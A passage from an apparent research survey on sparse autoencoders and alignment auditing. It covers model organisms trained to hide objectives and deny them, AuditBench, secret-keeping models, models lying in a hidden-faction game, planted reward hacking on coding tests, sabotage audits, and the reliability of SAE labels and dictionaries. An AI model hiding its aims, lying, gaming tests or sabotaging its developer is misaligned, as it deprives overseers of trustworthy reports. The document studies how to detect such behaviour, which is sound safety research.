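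Peng and colleagues (2025) also argue that SAEs are suited to discovering unknown concepts and not to acting on known ones. The question marks in the harmful-intent data are a small example, because nobody would have trained a probe to look for them. None of the main benchmarks measures discovery, which is hard to score when the right answer is unknown. Discovery needs baselines too, since, as a member of the DeepMind team pointed out in the discussion, other methods can also suggest hypotheses, and some of them need neither access to a model's internals nor a large initial investment. For a model with published dictionaries, the developer has already made that investment.

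Google released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after the negative results. The release is consistent with the earlier position of Smith and colleagues, who had said that they did not consider SAEs useless and wanted to keep them available for investigating unexplained failures. Google likewise presented the second suite in December as a tool for others. It also trained the new suite's chat dictionaries partly on conversations, which addresses one of the faults the team had found. Any group with access to a GPU can now test whether this is enough to match a linear probe on harmful intent.

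## Auditing tests on models known to hide something

Auditing tests can score how well auditors find what a model is hiding, because researchers planted it themselves. One team trains a model to have a particular aim or secret and to deny it when asked. Auditors who don't know the answer then search for it with a given set of tools, and the first team counts how often they succeed. Safety researchers call a model made for this purpose a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

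Some of the auditors' tools are black-box, meaning they need only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools, such as SAEs and steering, read or change the model's activations. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) note in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* that outsiders who examine a frontier model before release generally get only black-box access. Comparing the two kinds of tool on an open model therefore gives some idea of what these outsiders are missing.

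### The auditing game at Anthropic

Most of this work follows *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. They gave a model the hidden aim of getting high scores from reward models, which score answers during training, by exploiting their mistakes. They wrote documents about a fictional Oxford study that had found 52 such mistakes, including high scores for recipes that add chocolate for no reason. They trained the model on these documents, then trained it to exploit the mistakes and hide that it was doing so. One of the invented mistakes was giving very low scores to answers that admit a flaw in the training, so concealment was part of the aim.

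*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people investigated the model without knowing what it was hiding, and three of them found out. The interpretability part of the audit used an SAE that Anthropic had trained on this model's activations, with the fictional documents among the training text. An SAE trained this way is more likely to have a latent for the secret than a general-purpose one.

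Three of the four teams succeeded, but four teams are too few to rank the tools, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the game. Anthropic researchers later ran it again with AI agents as auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning were "key to winning". People outside a company normally have neither for its closed models.

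Auditors could also discover the secret without the SAE. When the researchers had the original model continue a text that described the assistant from the outside, 11.4% of the samples revealed something about the reward-model mistakes. At that rate, an auditor who took 20 samples would have a 91% chance of seeing at least one such remark. But outsiders could not compare the SAE with this or any other method, because Anthropic kept the model and the SAE private.

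### An open copy of the hidden aim

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. They used the same fictional documents, then trained the model to prefer answers that exploit many of the mistakes over answers that exploit few. They held five of the mistakes out of this stage, and the model learned to exploit those too. Finally, they trained it not to confess, using conversations in which Claude had tried to get it to reveal its aim. Afterwards it almost never confessed, even when the questioner already knew the secret. The sampling method that had exposed the original model in 11.4% of attempts also failed on it.

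They then examined the model with Goodfire's public SAE, which was trained without the altered model or the documents. They summed each latent's activation on the token that marks the assistant's turn, across all the prompts in one training set, and examined the 20 latents with the highest totals. One of these, latent 30277, fires where the model exploits a mistake, such as when it gives a country's population in brackets, writes a needless decimal point, recommends a film or encourages the user to vote. It also fires on the fictional documents. These habits have little in common except their origin, so a single latent that fires on all of them is a good clue that they share a cause.

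An auditor might still have missed it. In the original Llama, the latent fires mostly on technical text, including chemistry, and sometimes on text about machine learning. An auditor who saw a label based on those passages would have little reason to look further. The researchers also already knew the answer when they read the 20 latents. They did not run an auditing game with the copy, and they say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team.

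An SAE made for the ordinary chat model remained informative after the model went through three further stages of training, which is encouraging for groups that rely on published SAEs. Anthropic's audit had not tested this, because its SAE was made for the altered model.

### AuditBench

AuditBench replaces the single model with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and the human teams with an AI agent, which allowed more than 11,000 audits. The 14 planted behaviours range from obvious ones, such as constant flattery, to subtle ones, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or opposing AI regulation only when the conversation turns to specific laws.

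Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that show the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and other models on 40,000 documents that describe it. Many of these models admitted the behaviour. According to the March 2026 summary of *AuditBench*, the conversation-trained models did so on about 9% of test prompts and the document-trained models on 51%. The team therefore trained two versions of each model not to confess. The weaker training gave the model evasive answers to imitate, and the stronger training also penalized confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them produced 56 models.

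The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. Another language model judged whether any of them was right. In the default condition, the agent could only chat with the target. Each of the other 12 conditions added one tool. The agent audited each model 16 times per condition.

For the SAE tool, the team ran the target model on a fixed set of 50 general questions, encoded its layer-50 activations with Goodfire's SAE and took the 50 most active latents at each token, with their labels. A language model removed labels about grammar or formatting, as well as tokens whose labels had no common theme. The agent received the remaining list. It could not run the SAE on its own questions, which is a serious limitation for behaviours that appear only in particular contexts.

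| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the chat, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor has begun, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| The same three methods without a helper model | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
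| Summaries from Petri, an automatic auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied inputs and returned all the results at once. This accounted for most of the improvement, because the agent seldom used the same methods well on its own. In two thirds of the audits where the agent was able to make the audited model continue plain text, it never tried to.

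Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues give the SAE's overall score only in a chart, and conclude that SAEs and the logit lens, a white-box method that needs no dictionary, brought little benefit on any type of model. Their averages for all five white-box tools allow a rough estimate of the SAE's effect. Compared with ordinary chat, the tools gained an average of 6.7 points on document-trained models with the weaker concealment and changed the result by less than a point on the matching conversation-trained models. With the stronger concealment, they lost 3.5 and 3.8 points. The average over all four types is about zero. But steering towards honesty lost 13.2 points, so the other four tools must have gained about 3 points on average. The SAE was probably below that average, since the best white-box tools were another kind of steering and the activation oracles, which are language models trained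 to describe activations in words.

The SAE did best on a document-trained model that opposed AI regulation. The agent exposed this bias in 1 of 16 audits with ordinary chat, and in 8 when the SAE was added. The list of SAE labels included some about AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias showed. Activation oracles succeeded in 14 of 16 audits, and two of the black-box tools with a helper succeeded in 15. The team had tuned its tools, including the filter that selects which SAE labels the agent sees, on 12 models including this one, so the improvement may be larger than it would be on a new model.

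In another case, the agent failed to follow a clue from the SAE. The planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE's list of latents included some about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues call this kind of failure a tool-to-agent gap, and they expect it may narrow as agents improve. A person with time to read the list might also have got more from the same SAE.

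### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński and colleagues set a narrower task, in which the auditor knows what kind of secret to look for. They trained three families of models. The first gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The second follows an encoded instruction in the prompt but won't reveal the instruction. The third tailors its answers to whether the user is a man or a woman, but denies knowing which.

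The study used base models that already had published SAEs. The word and gender models are versions of the Gemma 2 9B chat model, covered by Gemma Scope, and the instruction model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, covered by Goodfire's SAE. Training a Gemma model took a single H100, so a university group could repeat this part of the study or train models to hide new secrets.

To pick informative latents, the researchers scored each one by its average activation on selected tokens and its density d, the share of tokens on which it fires in ordinary text:

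score = average activation × log(1/d)

The logarithm lowers the rank of latents that fire on nearly everything. With natural logarithms, a latent that averages 10 but fires on half of all tokens scores 6.9, while one that averages 2 and fires on one token in 4,000 scores 16.6. The auditor, a small language model, received either the labels of the top latents or the words closest to their directions.

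Two of the competing white-box tools need no dictionary. The logit lens applies the model's output step to an activation from a middle layer, which gives the words the model would be likely to produce if it stopped there. Token similarity compares the activation directly with the vectors the model uses for its input tokens.

The first three results columns cover ordinary requests, and the last three cover direct attempts to extract the secret. The word and gender columns give the percentage of correct guesses. The instruction columns give a score out of 100 for how closely the best of the auditor's five guesses matched the true instruction.

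| Help given to the auditor | Word | Instruction | Gender | Word, asked directly | Instruction, asked directly | Gender, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| SAE, labels | 62.4 | 19.9 | 85.4 | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| SAE, closest words | 84.7 | 35.0 | 57.6 | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| Logit lens | 84.0 | 18.5 | 68.2 | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Token similarity | 85.1 | 48.8 | 55.7 | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
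| Continuing a reply begun by the auditor | – | – | – | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Writing the user's side | – | – | – | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

Gemma Scope did no better on the secret word than methods that require only the model itself, and token similarity beat both versions of the SAE tool on the hidden instruction. SAEs did better only on gender, where an auditor using SAE labels was right about 85% of the time, compared with 68% for the logit lens and 50% for guessing. Gender is a broad property that a label can easily describe, whereas a secret word is easier to spot in a list of words. An auditor who doesn't know which kind of secret to expect would have to try both labels and word lists.

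The researchers also ran the white-box tools on the original Gemma and Llama models, which had no secret. SAE labels from the original Gemma left the auditor's accuracy at 50.0% on gender, so the useful signal had come from the planted knowledge. On the secret word, the labels lowered the auditor's accuracy from 42.1% to 19.0% because they were irrelevant and misled it.

The models usually refused when asked directly. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse without using its secret, so the activations may hold no trace of it. This would explain why every white-box tool nearly failed on the secret word. The black-box methods avoid the refusal and were right about gender over 95% of the time, which leaves little room for a dictionary to improve on them.

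### Latents labelled as deception

The auditors in these tests looked at the most active latents. A simpler approach is to search an explorer for "deception" and watch the latents it returns. In *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), four independent researchers tested this approach on models that had no planted secret but lied in a game.

Researchers adapted a party game in which players belong to hidden factions. The model reads an invented record of earlier rounds and learns that it leads the minority faction. The other players then demand to know which side it is on, and telling the truth would probably lose it the game. All 38 models lied at least once, although some played only a few times. The researchers then checked Gemma Scope latents on examples of the lying. Latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate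 on most of these examples, and only one, labelled as secrecy in interactions, activated reliably.

They also steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 latents whose Goodfire labels relate to deception. The model kept lying whether they turned these latents fully down or fully up. Steering a latent for bananas in the same way did stop the model from mentioning them, so it is unlikely that the steering was simply too weak.

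In a further experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts designed to elicit insider trading. They compared the average activation of every latent, regardless of its label, between responses in which the model made the trade and responses in which it refused. The two groups formed separate clusters. But the latents that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Quantity fields in structured data", which suggests that they tracked whether the response contained a trade. The distinctive wording of refusals could also have helped separate the groups. They report no accuracy on new examples and no comparison with a linear probe, so the experiment doesn't show that the latents detect dishonesty.

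The researchers describe their results as preliminary. Bluffing is part of such games, and a model might represent it differently from lying to a user. The latents that did not activate may also be accurately labelled for text about deception, which is all that the labels were based on. Even so, an auditor who was reassured by their inactivity would have missed these lies. By the standards of Lamsiyah and colleagues, a label based on selected activating texts is weak evidence of what a latent means. Moderate evidence requires the label to predict where the latent fires on unseen examples, including ones where it should not fire. Most latents returned by a search for "deception" have not passed such a test.

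### How realistic the planted behaviours are

Auditing tests resemble safety work more closely than the other comparisons do, because the auditor has to find a problem rather than classify examples of it. How well their results apply to real models depends on whether planted behaviour leaves the same kind of traces as behaviour that develops by itself.

Planting a secret may make it too easy to read from a model's activations. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models without unrelated conversations. The secret then affected the models' activations everywhere, and white-box tools worked unrealistically well on the word model. For the later version, the team added ten times as much ordinary chat as secret-related material. In their first study of a secret-word model, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, they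 had judged both white-box and black-box methods effective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues have the same concern about AuditBench, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model. If these changes favour white-box tools, the poor results for SAEs are even more discouraging.

Other features of the tests put SAEs at a disadvantage. The published SAEs were trained on the models before the behaviours were planted, so they may lack a latent for the planted behaviour. The way a behaviour is planted can also make it easier for black-box tools to find. In AuditBench, having the model continue plain text exposed over 80% of the behaviours in models trained on documents, probably because those models had learned the behaviours from plain text about them. It helped much less with models trained on conversations.

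The hardest models to audit were trained on conversations and had the stronger concealment. Auditors found the behaviour in an average of 22.2% of attempts. Nine of the 12 added tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. If a model with a real hidden behaviour resembled these, neither a public dictionary nor any other tool in the test would have helped much. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues say that nobody knows which of the four types is most like future frontier models, and recommend testing tools on all four.

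Model organisms can also have faults that nobody planted. After training the first set for AuditBench, the team discovered that many of the models with stronger concealment continued past the end of their reply and wrote the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the audit transcripts the team scanned. The cause was a mistake in the training data, so the team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. An auditor could easily have spent its time on this fault, and a white-box tool could have flagged it as a sign of something hidden.

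One way to make the tests more realistic is to let the behaviour develop through a process that could occur in ordinary training. A forum post, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, argues that when a model organism's training resembles the way the problem would arise in practice, its internal representations should also roughly match those that would arise in practice. It studies models that become misaligned after learning to cheat during reinforcement learning. Such models take more effort to make than a fine-tune on a few hundred examples, and their makers have less control over what the models learn, which makes the right answer to an audit less certain.

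Most of the tests also don't measure false alarms. In AuditBench, every model has a planted behaviour and the agent gets ten guesses, so a tool that raises many suspicions loses no points for the wrong ones. Auditors of a real model don't know whether there is anything to find. Anthropic included innocent models in a later test of its own methods. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two benign ones. If the auditor had known that there were three saboteurs, a random choice would have had a one in ten chance of being right. The saboteurs weren't trained to hide their behaviour, so they were easier to catch than the models in AuditBench.

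Outside groups could run a similar check with public dictionaries, because the unaltered Llama and Gemma chat models are free to download. They would give the agent the SAE labels for one of these models without revealing that the model is unaltered, and count how often the agent reports a hidden aim. The fall from 42.1% to 19.0% on the secret word suggests that irrelevant labels could produce many false reports.

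## Replication studies and the reliability of shared dictionaries

People who doubt a finding based on a published dictionary can check it in three ways. They can rerun the analysis on the same dictionary to catch mistakes. They can repeat it with a newly trained dictionary to see whether the finding depended on one training run. Or they can rebuild the published dictionary from its training text and settings to check that its documentation is complete and correct. Open weights make rerunning easy. Repeating is harder because two training runs produce partly different latents. Nobody outside Google or Alibaba can rebuild those companies' main suites.

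### Rerunning an analysis on the same dictionary

Each latent in a published dictionary has a fixed index number. On Neuronpedia, for example, latent 105770 in a layer-17 Llama Scope dictionary has the GPT-4o mini label "references to deception and betrayal, particularly in social and legal contexts". A reader with the dictionary name and number can tell exactly which direction a paper refers to and run the same latent on other texts. With a private dictionary, the reader would have only the paper's description of the latent.

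A paper that cites a latent has to identify the exact dictionary it came from. Gemma Scope 2 has several dictionaries for the same layer, with different widths and sparsity levels, and latent 500 in one is unrelated to latent 500 in another. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) gives the full name of the dictionary file, which specifies the model, layer, width and sparsity, and the version of SAELens used to encode the activations.

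Outsiders have continued other people's work in this way. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt Anthropic's model with a hidden aim, but examined its latents only briefly and left a fuller study to others. A forum post, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, continued that study using the materials they had released. A second post, *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, tracked latents by number through three stages of the model's training. It compared each latent's average activation on answers that conceal the aim with its average on answers that confess it. For latent 57634, the difference changed sign between the original Llama and the trained versions, so a researcher who had looked at only one of them could have misjudged what the latent indicates.

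Even a rerun on the same file may not produce identical numbers. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) concludes from its own attempt that a repository can guarantee byte-for-byte agreement only within a single software environment. Its code therefore includes one check that compares results within a tolerance on any machine and another that requires exact agreement in a fixed environment. Regenerating every number takes about three minutes on an ordinary processor.

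Studies that depend on a company's hosted tool are more likely to become hard to replicate, because the company can withdraw the tool. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced an interface for steering Llama 3 8B, but according to a February 2026 note, the company has since deprecated its SAE demo and API. Goodfire also released the weights of its 70B dictionary, so researchers can still rerun the auditing studies that used it.

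### Labels under other wordings and languages

Each label on Neuronpedia is a claim about a numbered latent, so outsiders can recheck it. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tests whether Gemma Scope 2 latents labelled with a topic also respond to that topic in another language or alphabet. Serbian suits this test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so researchers can change the alphabet without changing the words.

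Karne took 300 professionally translated sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Each had a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length for comparison, which made 3,600 texts. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected the poor ones. The first measurement was how far the sets of active latents overlap for two texts:

J = latents active on both texts / latents active on either text

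An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase had an average J of 0.39 across the layers of Gemma 3 27B, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. If each text activates 15 latents, the related pair shares about eight and the unrelated pair three or four. The dictionaries evidently contain latents that respond to meaning in more than one language.

The labels were less dependable. Karne took latents from four layers, choosing those that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and had labels describing a topic. Such latents should also fire on the same sentence in Serbian. They failed to fire on the Serbian up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase, and these failures were up to 1.35 times as common in Cyrillic as in Latin letters. The gap between English and Serbian grew in later layers. Nothing in the labels indicated this gap, and the pattern was the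 same with labels from two different language models.

The fourfold gap is probably an overestimate. Every latent in the test had already fired on English and Russian, which gave those languages an advantage, and Karne treats the figure as an upper limit. The comparison between alphabets does not have this problem. In both comparisons, only the last token of each sentence counted, so a latent that fired only on earlier tokens was recorded as a failure. Still, the latent for living rooms that missed the French translation was probably not an isolated case. A monitor that relied on a latent labelled as violent content could work in English and fail without warning in a language the model saw less often in training.

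Labels that describe a kind of behaviour can also fail within English. Ma and Liang (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied latents that fire more on reasoning than on other text, across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Between 45% and 90% of these latents fired on non-reasoning text when a few associated tokens were inserted. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated them and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not.

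Ma and Liang also argue mathematically that the sparsity penalty can favour a simple, stable cue that accompanies reasoning rather than reasoning itself, which varies from case to case. Deception varies too, so the latents that did not activate on the lies DeLeeuw and colleagues studied may have been tracking cues that accompany deception.

### Scores for labels

Developers often grade dictionaries by how well their labels work. One language model writes a label for a latent from example texts, and another uses the label to predict where the latent fires. The accuracy of these predictions should reflect the latent and its label, but van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) that accuracy depends heavily on arbitrary choices in the procedure.

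They scored about 250 latents from each of two models, Pythia-160M and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus. They varied one choice at a time and measured how consistently the latents kept their scores:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

The variance within a latent is how much its score changes when the procedure changes. An ICC (intraclass correlation coefficient) of 1 means every latent keeps its score, and a value near zero means the differences between latents are small compared with the noise. For example, if the variance between latents is 0.01 and the variance within a latent is 0.03, the ICC is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 0.25. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M.

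| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random sample of example texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The four columns are common scoring methods. In simulation, the language model predicts the activation at each token. In detection, it separates passages that activate the latent from those that don't. Fuzzing tests whether marked tokens fit the label, and purity measures whether strong activations occur only on the labelled concept.

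Drawing a different random sample of texts changed most scores. The choice of sample accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the design of the SAE accounted for less than 7%. The mean detection score was steadier than individual scores, staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. But the ten best latents from one random sample overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as two sets of ten latents picked at random would. Researchers who look for deception only among an explorer's highest-scoring latents are therefore selecting partly at random.

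Some of the variation may be real, since a latent for programming should score differently on code and on encyclopedia articles. But scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, two collections of general text, where specialization is a less likely explanation. A low ICC can also mean that the latents are all about equally good. The study measured only whether scores are consistent, so even a perfectly stable score could rest on a wrong idea of what makes a latent interpretable.

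### Latents that recur across random seeds

SAE training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their seeds. According to Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, only 30% of the latents were shared between runs.

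Researchers usually compare each latent's direction d with all the directions d′ in the other dictionary and take the best match:

match = max cos(d, d′)

A latent counts as shared if its cosine similarity to a latent in the other dictionary is at least 0.7. This threshold allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, but unrelated directions are hardly ever that close in a space with hundreds of dimensions. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) rotated one dictionary at random before comparing it with another, and no latent reached 0.7.

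The fraction of latents that dictionaries share depends on how they were trained. Paulo and Belrose found that it rises with longer training and falls when more latents can be active at once. They also found that ReLU SAEs with a penalty on the sum of activations share more latents than TopK SAEs of similar sparsity. Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds and 1 billion tokens. With 64 active latents per token, 64% of the latents had a match in both of the other runs. This fell to 56% with 128 active latents and 3% with 256.

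At a match rate of 30%, a group that trains its own dictionary for Llama 3 8B would find no counterpart for about 70% of the latents in another group's dictionary. But the missing latents may matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the latents that recur carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones have little individual effect and mostly fire on rare details of wording.

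Gerasimov and colleagues also found that groups of unstable latents often cover the same region of activation space in every run, even though no single latent recurs. For example, suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine between directions from different sets is 0.67, so the usual test would count no shared latents. In such a case, a safety finding about the whole group could still hold after retraining, even though a finding about one latent would not.

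### Latents that change with dictionary size

A wider dictionary differs from a narrower one in more than its extra latents. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of different sizes by moving latents from one to the other. They developed the method on GPT-2 Small and tested it on two Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

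Leask and colleagues added each latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.4 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error, which means they captured information the smaller dictionary lacked. More similar latents tended to increase the error because the smaller dictionary already covered them. For example, if both dictionaries have a latent for a property present at strength 3, the combined dictionary adds it twice and reconstructs it at strength 6. The team could move gradually from the smaller dictionary to the larger by adding the new latents first and then exchanging the similar ones.

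Latents can also split. A narrow dictionary may have one latent for legal language where a wide one has separate latents for contracts, court rulings and statutes. He et al. describe a related problem called absorption, in which a specific latent activates instead of a broader one in some cases the broader one would otherwise cover. They suggest that splitting and absorption may explain why, among their dictionaries trained on attention outputs, those with about 65,000 latents recovered the model's performance less reliably than those with 16,000. In safety monitoring, a broad latent for deception could fail to activate on exactly the cases that a narrower latent has absorbed.

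Conversely, a dictionary may merge properties that often occur together, even if the model represents them separately, because training penalizes two active latents more than one. McDougall and colleagues list such false combinations among the problems they hope Gemma Scope 2 will help people study. Failing to find a latent for a property in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent that property.

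### Finding stable latents without retraining

The direct way to find out whether a latent is stable is to train more dictionaries, but this removes much of the benefit of downloading one. McDougall and colleagues released dictionaries trained with additional seeds for four layers of every Gemma 3 model in the suite, but only for one combination of width and sparsity. Researchers who use that combination at those layers can look for their latent in the other versions with very little compute.

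Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single training run which latents are stable. They gave a simple classifier six measurements of each latent, including how often it fires, how strongly it fires and how much worse the reconstruction is without it. The classifier separated stable from unstable latents with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency alone.

The best single predictor, with an AUC of 0.82, was neighbour crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent's direction and the ten closest directions in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions recurred more often, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated directions to be more stable. A crowded latent might match a nearby direction in the other run without being the same latent, so they also compared when the matched latents fire. The median correlation between their activations was 0.90,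 which suggests that most pairs were the same latent.

A classifier trained on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on dictionaries for two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 Small it reached 0.77, but only after rescaling the six measurements to suit that model. Without rescaling it scored 0.41, worse than guessing. It also did much worse when trained on dictionaries from early in training and applied to later ones. The classifier excluded the hardest cases, latents that recurred in only one of the other runs. All the dictionaries were TopK SAEs for models with at most 410 million parameters, whereas Gemma Scope's are JumpReLU SAEs for models many times larger. For now, crowding is a useful hint about whether a Gemma Scope latent would recur, but it can't replace training a second dictionary with a different seed.

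### Rebuilding a dictionary from its training text

Because the training text for Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope is proprietary, outsiders can't rebuild those suites or train the random versions that Korznikov and colleagues recommend for comparison.

Gemma Scope 2 is slightly more open. McDougall and colleagues took the user prompts for its chat dictionaries from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and generated the answers with the Gemma models. The chat dictionaries started as copies of the public base-model dictionaries, so another group could approximately repeat this last stage of training, lacking only the pretraining text.

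He et al. used a public sample of about 10 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, for their Qwen3-Instruct SAE suite. They kept 10% for evaluation and report the learning rate, batch size and other main settings, so another group could train similar dictionaries. However, they had not yet released the weights, so readers could not check the latent they used to steer refusals. Llama Scope offers both public weights and public training text.

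Retraining on the same text wouldn't produce an identical dictionary unless the seed, data order and software also matched. But the rebuilt dictionary should have a similar reconstruction error and contain the latents that recur across seeds. If it doesn't, the published description is probably missing something important.

### Very large activations in released dictionaries

The usual quality measures can also mislead people who choose between published dictionaries. In many language models, a few tokens (often the first in a text) have activations far larger than the rest. Most of the variance then lies along a single direction, called the first principal component or PC1. Delisle and Tan measured its share at 97% in GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen2.5 7B. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well looks accurate even if it reconstructs everything else badly. The error outside PC1 is approximately:

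unexplained outside PC1 ≈ unexplained overall / (1 − PC1's share)

For GPT-2, an overall error of 0.4% equals 0.4% / 0.03, or about 13%, of the variance outside the first principal component (PC1). The Qwen2.5 dictionaries that Delisle and Tan trained explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

The same direction can distort the search for important latents. Researchers often rank latents by how much worse the model predicts text when they remove each one. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no match in a second training run, compared with 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

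A two-dimensional example shows the likely cause. Suppose PC1 is (1, 0) and an activation vector is (10, 0). One SAE can represent this vector with a single latent pointing along (1, 0). Another can use two latents with directions (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each with an activation of 10, because their second entries cancel. Removing the second latent leaves about (5, 8.7), which has a large second entry that the original vector lacked, so the model's predictions get worse. The removed latent looks important, but it belongs to only one of many possible ways to build the same vector, and the next training run will probably produce a different one.

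The two-latent solution has activations that sum to 20 instead of 10, so a penalty on the sum should discourage it. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Their results are compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable latents usually matter more, because over the whole dictionary, important latents were slightly more likely to recur in every model. The reversal affected only the very top of the ranking.

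Delisle and Tan then measured the error outside PC1 in 44 published checkpoints from the two Gemma Scope suites, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, and tested six from Qwen-Scope separately. For each model, the table shows one narrow dictionary from a middle or later layer, with roughly 20 to 50 active latents per token.

| Dictionary | Layer | Unexplained overall | Unexplained outside PC1 |
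|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B | 21 | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B | 13 | 16.6% | 36.2% |
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 37.1% | 37.8% |
| OpenAI, GPT-2 Small | 8 | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| *Qwen-Scope*, Qwen3 8B, largest activations excluded | 18 | 32.9% | 33.7% |
| *Qwen-Scope*, Qwen3 8B, all activations | 18 | 22.5% | 2,077% |

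The Gemma Scope 2 dictionary has less than half the overall error of the Llama Scope dictionary, but outside the first principal component (PC1) their errors are about equal. Because the underlying models differ, these results don't allow a fair comparison of the two suites. They do show how unreliable overall error is for comparing them.

The last row shows what can happen when a user doesn't know how a dictionary's makers prepared their data. Alibaba removed extremely large activations before training but did not publish the cutoff. These activations make up about 0.8% of those in the test, or roughly one token in each 128-token passage. The dictionary never learned to reconstruct them, and its errors on them are enormous. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median size. All three removed the same activations at layers 7 and 18, but the highest removed none at layer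 30, so the result there depends on the cutoff.

The most widely used dictionaries do fairly well. In the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 87% and 92% of the 50 most important latents recurred across seeds. This problem therefore probably doesn't affect the Gemma half of the SHIFT study, which also ranked latents by their effect. However, all the evidence about seeds comes from these new SAEs, which were trained on only 5 million distinct tokens, and longer training might change the numbers. The 44 published checkpoints were tested only for reconstruction error.

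### One flaw in many studies

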